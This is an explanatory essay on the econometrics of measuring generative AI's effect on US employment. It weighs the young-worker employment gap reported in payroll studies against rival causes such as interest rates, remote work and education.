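Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks and abilities. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 rate each task. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality, and an occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks qualify. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an index from abilities instead. According to *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), they matched ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities, then weighted the abilities by how much each occupation relies on them.

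These scores measure what AI could do, while a newer kind measures what people use it for. AI companies sort samples of chatbot conversations by the O*NET task each resembles, and an occupation scores highly if many conversations concern its tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index does this for conversations with Claude and also records whether users hand a task over or work through it with the model. The two kinds of score can differ. According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical occupations have high potential exposure but low actual use.

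Researchers then group the occupations by score. *Practice Makes Perfect* compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter, and other studies use fifths. Some studies use the score directly instead of forming groups, so an occupation with twice the exposure should show twice the effect.

### The regression and the event study

The calculation is the same difference-in-differences as in the invented example of two industries, but with hundreds of occupations and many months at once. A typical equation is

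yₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + β(Eₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Here yₒₜ is the outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the logarithm of employment. Eₒ is the occupation's exposure, and Postₜ is 0 before the date chosen as AI's start and 1 from then on. Each occupation has its own constant, αₒ, which absorbs permanent differences between occupations, such as there being more cashiers than actuaries. Each month has its own constant, λₜ, which absorbs anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. The error term ε is whatever remains. The coefficient β is how much more the outcome changed after the starting date for each extra unit of exposure.

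If Eₒ is 1 for exposed jobs and 0 for the rest, a β of −0.10 means that employment in exposed jobs grew roughly 10% less than in other jobs. Exposed jobs might have shrunk by 10% while the others stayed flat, or grown by 10% while the others grew by 20%. β is roughly the same in both cases, so it is not a count of jobs lost. If AI raised or lowered employment everywhere by the same proportion, the monthly constants would absorb that effect and β would not include it.

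β measures an effect of AI only under parallel trends. When researchers use the score as a dose, they need a stronger version, in which occupations at every level of exposure would have followed the same path without AI.

An event study replaces the single β with a separate coefficient for each period:

yₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ(Eₒ × 1[t = k]) + εₒₜ

The term 1[t = k] equals 1 in period k and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out one reference period, usually the last one before the starting date, so each βₖ measures how much the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in period k differs from the gap in the reference period. Researchers plot these coefficients in time order. Coefficients near zero before the starting date support parallel trends, and an effect of AI should move them away from zero afterwards.

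Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, ran this kind of regression on US job postings and on monthly moves out of work. They converted the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues into a predicted share of workers who use AI. An extra ten percentage points of predicted use was associated with 2.7% fewer postings, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8% to a small rise. The effect on the rate at which workers became unemployed was also indistinguishable from zero, and the event study for job loss was flat before and after ChatGPT. These results are good evidence against mass layoffs through 2025, but weaker evidence about postings, because the postings data end in February 2025 and AI use differs between occupations by far more than ten points.

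### A 19% shortfall among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, found a large gap between more and less exposed jobs, but only for people at the start of their careers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The August 2026 version, which updates a paper from a year earlier, follows firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It also uses a smaller set of firms with data back to 2018 to examine trends before ChatGPT. The economists sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of tasks.

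The data show no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones, a shortfall that had widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

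If both groups start at 100, the exposed group falls to 89 and the less exposed group grows to 110. The exposed group therefore ends about 19% below the 110 it would have reached had it kept pace. The same gap is 21 percentage points when measured as the difference between the two growth rates. Growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for 10 of those points, or about half.

That growth matters because some of it could itself be an effect of AI. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of employment in this age group in November 2022, so the changes for every 100 young workers were roughly these:

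| Jobs held by workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 57 | 50.7 | −11% |
| Less exposed | 43 | 47.3 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98.0 | −2% |

Suppose AI changed which jobs young people took but not how many of them had one. Without AI, both groups would then have shrunk by 2%, and exposed jobs would have employed about 55.9 people instead of 50.7. That is a shortfall of 9% due to AI, less than half of the headline figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which workers switched between more and less exposed jobs had not changed much, but that rate doesn't count graduates who would once have become programmers and instead start out in less exposed jobs. This kind of spillover raises employment in the comparison group, so the gap between the groups overstates AI's effect on exposed jobs.

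#### Hiring, automation and pay

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. National survey data show something similar for a broader group. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined exposure scores with the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. After language models arrived, unemployed workers' chances of finding work fell more for those who scored highly on both measures than for others, while rates of job loss changed about equally across the groups.

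Slower hiring helps explain why Hartley and colleagues could find no rise in layoffs even though young people's job prospects worsened. It also resembles the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people can lose their place in an occupation without anyone being dismissed. But a hiring freeze during an ordinary slowdown would produce much the same pattern.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Using the Claude data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated use that automates a task from use that complements a worker. Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in automating use (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with employment growth about ten percentage points lower. This association weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment growth among young workers, but was associated with growth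 about 2.4 points higher among those aged 41 to 49. The economists consider these results their most direct evidence about the mechanism.

Base pay, by contrast, has barely diverged between more and less exposed jobs. This may be because employers are slow to change salaries. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of income in many of the most exposed occupations.

#### The authors' reservations

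When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, employment growth for young workers was about 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut this gap to about 9 points, with a standard error of about 5. It is hard to know which estimate is better. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the comparison is close to one between graduate and non-graduate jobs. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less employable, the larger estimate includes that effect as well as any effect of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes some of AI's real effect. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

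The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They conflict in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. The Census Bureau's revision of the survey's population weights explains part of the conflict, but counting respondents without weights widens the national gap to only 4.7 points.

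ADP's sample seriously limits how far the 19% applies. It has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the country, and it includes only firms that stayed in business and stayed with ADP. A young person who didn't get a job at one of those firms may have found a similar job elsewhere.

Some of the estimates also depend on how the economists processed the data. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the economists filled in many of them from the same worker's other months. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 12% with those additions and by 8% without them. The estimates are less stable for comparisons within the same firm, which earlier versions of the paper emphasized because they remove the effect of any shock to a whole company. Under the original rules for choosing firms, the relative decline for the most exposed fifth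 was about 11% in the August 2025 version. With the updated data, it is about 5% and no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth remained large, at about 12%.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their short summary of the new version, the three economists call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They think the results are consistent with the hypothesis that AI has begun to affect entry-level work.

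### How much depends on the score

A score based on chatbot conversations reflects who uses that chatbot as well as what AI can do. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of the traffic from businesses that connect to it directly. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and generate less than 1% of consumer conversations.

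In *Who Uses AI*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much the choice of exposure score matters by running the same difference-in-differences regression with different scores, keeping the 2015–2024 survey data and the controls the same. Some scores came directly from usage data, and others used Anthropic's method of combining usage with the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The table shows how much a worker's chance of being employed changed after 2022, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

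| Source of the exposure score | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Consumer use of Claude, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Consumer use of Claude, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| Business use of Claude, February 2026 | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.19 |
| Microsoft Copilot, adjusted to match the workforce | −0.11 |
| Anthropic's combined score | −0.14 |
| Anthropic's combined score, adjusted to match the workforce | −0.01 |

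Among the unadjusted scores, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Switching to a later release of the same company's data almost doubles the estimate, even though the employment data are identical. When Yin and Ogut replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of the workforce, the estimate for Copilot fell by 42%. The estimate for Anthropic's combined score fell by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero.

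They also report that the combined score implied lower employment when it used consumer data from Claude and higher employment when it used business data from Claude, in all three releases they could compare. However, none of the positive estimates was distinguishable from zero, and the business data give a negative estimate when used on their own, as the table shows.

The adjustment moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking, ahead of programmers and actuaries. These are very large occupations, so the adjusted score may partly reflect how many people hold a job rather than how much of the job AI can do. The estimate near zero is therefore not necessarily correct. But different usage-based scores give quite different estimates, and a researcher who reports only one doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.

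Hartley and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their estimate for job postings was small and uncertain when they used task ratings. When they used Anthropic's combined score, ten extra points of predicted AI use were associated with a statistically significant 11% fewer postings. They prefer the task ratings because companies already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, which would make usage high in jobs that were declining anyway.

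Sorting conversations by task is another source of error. Yin and Ogut describe research in which more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one sample were classified as editing written materials, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task.

Even an accurate exposure score goes out of date as jobs change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores individual job advertisements and tracks their exposure by quarter. Average exposure has declined, mostly in the occupations that were originally most exposed. If employers are removing work that AI can do from those jobs, a fixed score describes the jobs as they used to be and misses a change that AI may have caused.

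These problems affect some findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* more than others. The 19% shortfall is based on task ratings, not usage data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five alternative scores. With each score, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10% to 13%. The problems affect the finding about automation more, because it relies entirely on conversations with Claude. That finding held with later releases of the data, but those come from the same company.

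### Why a flat pre-period is not proof

Even with a better exposure score, more and less exposed jobs might not have followed parallel trends without AI. Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption with an event study, in which the coefficients before the starting date should be near zero. Many studies fail even this check. For example, Yin and Ogut found significant differences before the starting date with six of their ten scores.

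Passing the check isn't enough either, since another cause can arrive at the same time as AI, as the change in interest rates did in the invented example of two industries. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) therefore treats the earlier coefficients as descriptive evidence about trends, not as proof.

The check can also miss a difference that existed before AI. Suppose that, even without AI, exposed jobs would have lost one percentage point a year relative to other jobs, and each coefficient has a standard error of two points. Three years before the starting date, the gap is only three points from its level at that date. This is within the usual margin of error of about four points, so the test does not detect it. By June 2026, the same drift has added 3.6 points to the apparent effect of AI. Jonathan Roth showed in *Pre-test with Caution*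 (2022) that such tests often miss differences large enough to matter. He also found that the bias can get worse if researchers proceed only when the test finds no difference, because they are then selecting the cases where chance has hidden the trend.

#### Asking how wrong the assumption would have to be

In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth ask how badly the parallel trends assumption would have to fail to overturn a result, which is more useful than asking whether the assumption holds. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), guidance for researchers now recommends this kind of check.

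Write each event-study coefficient as the sum of two parts:

βₜ = τₜ + dₜ

Here τₜ is the effect of AI, and dₜ is the drift between exposed and unexposed jobs that would have happened anyway. Before the starting date τₜ is zero, so the coefficients show only the drift. Afterwards nobody can observe the two parts separately, but the earlier drift suggests how large the later drift might be. One version of the method assumes that the drift's change from one later period to the next is at most M̄ times its largest period-to-period change before the starting date. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) explains that setting M̄ to 1 means later violations of parallel trends are no larger than the worst earlier one.

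In this invented example, the starting date is the end of 2022 and the gap is in percentage points:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between exposed and other jobs | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

The largest yearly change before the starting date was two points, between 2020 and 2021. If M̄ is 1, unrelated drift could have moved the gap by up to two points a year, or four points by 2024. The effect of AI in 2024 would then still be negative, between −10 and −2. If M̄ is 1.5, drift could account for all six points, and the range reaches zero. A researcher would report that the result holds unless later disturbances were at least 1.5 times as large as the worst earlier one. The full method also allows for sampling error, which widens the ranges, especially when the earlier coefficients are imprecise.

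The other version assumes that the slope of the drift changes by no more than M from one period to the next. If M is zero, the earlier trend continues in a straight line (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). Larger values allow more curvature. This version suits cases where the two groups were already moving apart steadily.

#### Applying this to the payroll data

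In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs was already changing relative to the least exposed jobs before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell all the way back by the time of the release. By June 2026 it had fallen by another 17 points.

This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures and ignores sampling error. Unrelated drift of 4.7 points a year since November 2022 would account for the whole 17 points. That drift is only a little more than a third of the 13-point rise, most of which probably happened within about a year, so the range includes zero once M̄ is slightly above a third. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line weakens the case for AI just as much. The gap was falling by about 5.4 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022. At that rate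 it would have fallen by another 19 points by June 2026, more than the 17 points it actually fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good reply to extending the earlier decline in a straight line. If exposed jobs fell before November 2022 only because a pandemic boom was wearing off, the fall should have stopped once they were back at their earlier level. Instead it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were steady and then falling. The pandemic was also exceptional, so judging later years by it may be too strict.

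Their argument that the decline is not entirely a return to normal is persuasive. It does not show that AI caused the rest, since another lasting change could have sustained the decline as the boom faded. Any such change would have to affect the young far more than experienced workers in the same occupations. A long slowdown in hiring might do that, because newcomers depend most on hiring, and *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the recent gap with what happened during and after earlier recessions.

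## Testing the exposure results against earlier periods and rival causes

Researchers can run a placebo test in time by applying today's exposure scores to years before generative AI existed. If young people had a similar decline in employment in the more exposed jobs in 2002, something other than language models caused it, and the same cause may be operating now. The pattern alone would then not be enough to identify AI as the cause of the recent decline. The test can't show that AI has no effect, because different causes can produce the same pattern in employment data.

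### Similar gaps after 2001 and 2008

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University ran this test in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover private employment by industry, state and age. They scored each industry by the occupations it employs and called the top fifth exposed. They then compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44:

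R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

Each term is the logarithm of a group's employment. The change in R over time is a triple difference, because it compares two periods, two kinds of industry and two age groups. Older workers are a second comparison group, so the subtraction removes any decline in an exposed industry that is proportionally equal at every age and leaves only the extra loss among the young.

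The table shows the change in each group's log employment in the 21 states with data for all three episodes. A change of −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10%.

| Group | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
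| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent triple difference means that young workers' employment in exposed industries ended about 16% lower than expected from the other three groups. The results around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 are almost the same size, with differences well within the margin of error. Language models could not have caused either of the earlier gaps. Older software might have contributed, since the work rated as doable by a language model may include work that earlier computers could take over.

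Weak hiring is not unique to the recent episode either. Meng and Chen split the young workers' relative loss into fewer arrivals and more departures. When they counted only new hires who were still employed at the end of the quarter, weaker hiring made up about 62% of the loss in the recent episode, 62% after 2001 and 21% after 2008. When they counted every hire, including people who left within weeks, departures made up the larger share of the loss in all three episodes.

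Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier episodes, while recently their employment rose slightly, though by an amount within the margin of error. Most of this difference arises because the earlier episodes included recessions and the latest one did not. Older workers in other industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes and gained them recently. Relative to those workers, employment among older workers in exposed industries was unchanged after 2001, slightly higher after 2008 and about 5% lower in the recent episode. The difference between episodes therefore gives little support to the idea that AI does beginners' work and spares experienced staff.

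The recent gap is unusual for a period without a recession. Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, so the recent gap of −0.178 is far outside the normal range. A recession-sized gap in a growing economy could be evidence of AI's effect, but a sceptic could reply that hiring for office jobs after 2022 was as weak as in a recession, even though the wider economy was growing.

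The result also depends on which industries count as a fair comparison. Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the label "exposed" 999 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. When any industry could receive the label, a gap that large almost never appeared (p = 0.002). When the label could move only between industries in the same broad sector, it appeared fairly often (p = 0.121), and the result was no longer statistically significant.

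Exposed industries cluster in a few sectors, such as finance and professional services. If young workers in those sectors did badly for a few years for any reason, exposure would look like the cause under an unrestricted shuffle. The restricted shuffle, which stays within sectors, guards against that, but it leaves less variation to test and discounts any effect AI has on a whole sector. Its result shows that these data cannot separate exposure from sector very well, not that exposure had no effect.

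A second source, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, gives less consistent results. The gap for workers aged 22 to 25 is only −0.018 between November 2022 and June 2025, but −0.127 between July 2025 and September 2026. AI agents would explain such a late start better than chatbots would. However, when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight instead of adding up employment nationally, the later gap shrank to −0.020 and was indistinguishable from zero. Even the larger estimate is fragile, because under the test that Rambachan and Roth proposed, unrelated drift only 7% as large as the worst disturbance before ChatGPT would overturn it.

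### A decline that began in early 2022

An effect of ChatGPT should not appear before its release in November 2022. Frank and colleagues tested this by using monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation and state was claiming benefits. Before the pandemic, workers in highly exposed occupations were much less likely to be claiming benefits than other workers. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when office workers could work from home, then began to narrow in early 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

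Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations rose from an unusually low point in early 2022, then levelled off near its pre-pandemic level after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were replacing more of these workers as it spread, the risk should have kept rising. A few states are exceptions, including California and Washington, where many technology companies are based and where risk in computer occupations rose after the launch. Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause there.

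Unemployment insurance claims are of little use for studying new graduates, who often can't claim because they have never had a job. Frank and colleagues therefore used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and this decline also began before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes did worse at getting well-paid jobs in general, which points to a poor market for graduates rather than a problem only in exposed work.

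Job postings began to fall at about the same time. Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) found that postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different exposure score. It reports that postings for exposed occupations were already falling behind before the launch, and that the gap stabilized after 2023.

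The speed of the early decline is also hard to attribute to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service since November 2022 had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Employers could have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but few had reason to do so before November 2022.

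Liberty Street Economics and Iscenko and Curto Millet both found that postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations declined roughly in parallel. This seems to conflict with the payroll data, in which only young workers fell behind. The conflict may arise because the youngest group depends on new hires to maintain its size. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds join it, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look like a decline specific to young workers.

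Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection. If late entry into graduate jobs were producing the gap, it should disappear in jobs that people enter at 18. But they found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. The ageing effect could still matter there, but only if firms had cut hiring more in exposed occupations than in others, and those cuts would still need explaining.

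### Rival causes

Office work changed in several ways between 2020 and 2022, and most of these changes affected the occupations that now score highly for AI exposure. One way to test a rival cause is to measure how strongly it affects each occupation and add that measure to the regression. If the rival cause explains the gap in employment growth, the coefficient on AI exposure should shrink. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for workers aged 22 to 25. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

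| Rival cause in the regression | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

If we take the results at face value, only education makes much difference. But controlling for a rival cause removes its effect only to the extent that the measure captures that cause, and some of these measures are poor.

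#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, almost exactly when postings for exposed jobs peaked. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms hire less. If rates caused the gap, hiring should have fallen most in the occupations most sensitive to borrowing costs, and it should have recovered as rates came down.

In the insurance data, the shrinking advantage of exposed occupations closely follows the Fed's policy rate. Once Frank and colleagues account for that rate, including the period after ChatGPT's release adds less than 0.1% to the variation their model explains. This result isn't decisive, because rates were near zero until March 2022 and high throughout 2023. Their path therefore looks a lot like a single jump around ChatGPT's release, which leaves a regression little information for separating the two effects.

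Iscenko and Curto Millet offer a placebo test that avoids this problem. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others during the hiring slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. They note that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

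Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who conducted the payroll study, disagree in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They used estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in monetary policy. Construction workers are very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI, and across all occupations, higher AI exposure goes with lower sensitivity to rates. The employment gap appears in occupations both above and below the median sensitivity. But Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same estimates in support of their case, because workers whose tasks are easy to automate were among those hit harder by monetary policy.

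The estimates by Zens and colleagues don't distinguish young workers from old, and they come from before 2020, when interest rates worked mainly through industries that make goods. Meng and Chen built a separate measure of sensitivity to interest rates, but it hardly predicted which industries slowed between 2022 and 2024, so they could not rule out interest rates either.

The payroll gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Interest rates are therefore a good candidate for what started the decline, but a weak explanation for why it continued.

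In the same reply, published in February, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the earlier part of the decline was probably due, at least partly, to causes other than AI. When they compared exposed and other jobs within the same firm in the same month, the decline became significant only in 2024. A 2024 start fits the speed at which companies adopt software much better than an earlier one. In the August revision, the within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but they were more sensitive to the choice of method, so the 2024 date is less certain than it seemed in February.

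#### The end of the technology hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell steeply. If this hiring swing explains the gap, the gap should be concentrated in computer jobs and technology firms, and it should close once employment returns to its pre-pandemic trend.

The evidence fits neither prediction well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Exposed jobs also kept declining relative to other jobs after the pandemic boom ended. In the insurance data, the increase in risk also extended to office administration, architecture and law. The end of the boom probably explains much of the decline in 2022 and part of what happened to programmers afterwards,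 but not the wider gap between exposed and other jobs.

#### The tax treatment of research

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the whole cost of research, including software developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From the 2022 tax year, they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the United States would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five-year schedule began at the year's midpoint, and it owed tax on the other $900,000.

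Losing the immediate tax deduction for research would be expected to reduce jobs for developers and researchers from 2022, with little direct effect on customer service or clerical work. The gap is broader than that, which counts against the tax change as a general explanation. Congress also restored the deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap was wider a year later, although hiring may take longer than that to respond. Frank and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed estimate of how the tax change affected employment, so even its effect on software jobs is still a guess.

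#### Remote work and offshoring

Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and they need more supervision than experienced staff. Remote work makes both harder, so a firm that goes remote has a reason to prefer experienced staff. This predicts a shift away from junior staff in jobs that people can do from home, even where AI is of little use.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared the effects of AI exposure and suitability for remote work, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations suited to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI (the rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In separate regressions, an increase of two standard deviations in either measure predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior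 share of new hires by 2025. When they included both measures in the same regression, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

When two measures are this closely related, an analysis can attribute the effect of the less accurate one to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also looked at firms' actual behavior and found that, among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller proportion of juniors.

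Yet in the payroll data, controlling for the same remote-work measure reduces the AI estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by the seniority of the role and use online career profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age and use payroll records. It is not clear which of these differences matters, so remote work remains a serious rival explanation.

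Offshoring is a related possibility, because if someone can do a job from home in Ohio, someone in India may be able to do it too. If offshoring were the whole explanation, losses would appear only in jobs that don't require a person to be present. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs that do, including bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Neither offshoring nor remote work is therefore likely to be the whole explanation, but none of these studies measured how many jobs had moved abroad.

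Remote work and AI may also have acted together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. If he is right, some of the decline required both causes, and no regression can divide that part between them. Controlling for remote work would then remove part of AI's effect.

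#### Education

School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, and demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Either would hurt young people in graduate occupations whether or not AI could do the work, but should have little effect on AI-exposed jobs that don't need a degree.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall and differed only slightly by AI exposure. But where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. Poor preparation at college can't explain this second pattern, which extended to workers up to age 30.

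Frank and colleagues add indirect evidence about skills from three million university syllabi. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks found work faster than others. If AI had made those skills worthless, we would expect these graduates to take longer. The effect is small, though, and students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

Controlling for education still weakens the result more than any other control in the table, though it may also remove part of AI's real effect. Among firms followed since 2021, the estimate with this control is smaller than its standard error.

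### What AI explains better than its rivals

AI is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Exposed jobs were already declining in early 2022, before employers had tools that could replace anyone outside a few programming tasks. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom both fit that timing. The concentration among young workers also appeared around 2001 and 2008, so it is not specific to AI.

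AI's main advantage over the rival causes is that it can explain the gap across a wider range of jobs. Changes in research taxes mostly affect developers, remote work affects jobs that people can do at home, and weaker schooling affects graduates. The gap also appears among receptionists and file clerks, who are outside all three groups. A combination of rival causes could explain the gap in the same jobs, but AI does so with one mechanism. Interest rates could also affect all these jobs, but they don't easily explain the years after the peak.

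Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. None of the rival causes obviously predicts this difference, but Meng and Chen could not confirm it in the household survey. Their estimate of it was small and very imprecise, and a difference in the same direction was already present between 2018 and 2021.

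The steady widening of the gap, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues list among their reasons for thinking that AI matters, is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts against a temporary shock, but a single permanent cut in hiring would also make the gap widen for years. Suppose everyone enters exposed jobs at 22 and stays, and the number entering falls by 21% in November 2022 and then holds steady. Each year, the smaller intakes make up one more of the four ages in the 22-to-25 group. The group would be 14% short by July 2025 and 19% short by June 2026, compared with actual figures of 15% and 19%. This would also explain how the gap in postings could stabilize after 2023 while the gap in employment kept growing.

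Real careers are less orderly than that, and with normal turnover the group would adjust faster. Still, the calculation suggests that if the cause was a one-time change, such as the move to remote work, the gap should stop growing by about the end of 2026 and start to appear among workers in their late twenties. If AI is taking over more entry-level work as it improves, hiring into exposed jobs should keep falling relative to other jobs, and the gap should keep widening in 2027.

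## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

If AI is replacing young accountants, their numbers should fall most at firms that use AI. Exposure scores cannot show whether this is happening, because every accountant gets the same score, even those whose employers have banned chatbots. Checking it requires data on which firms or workers use AI.

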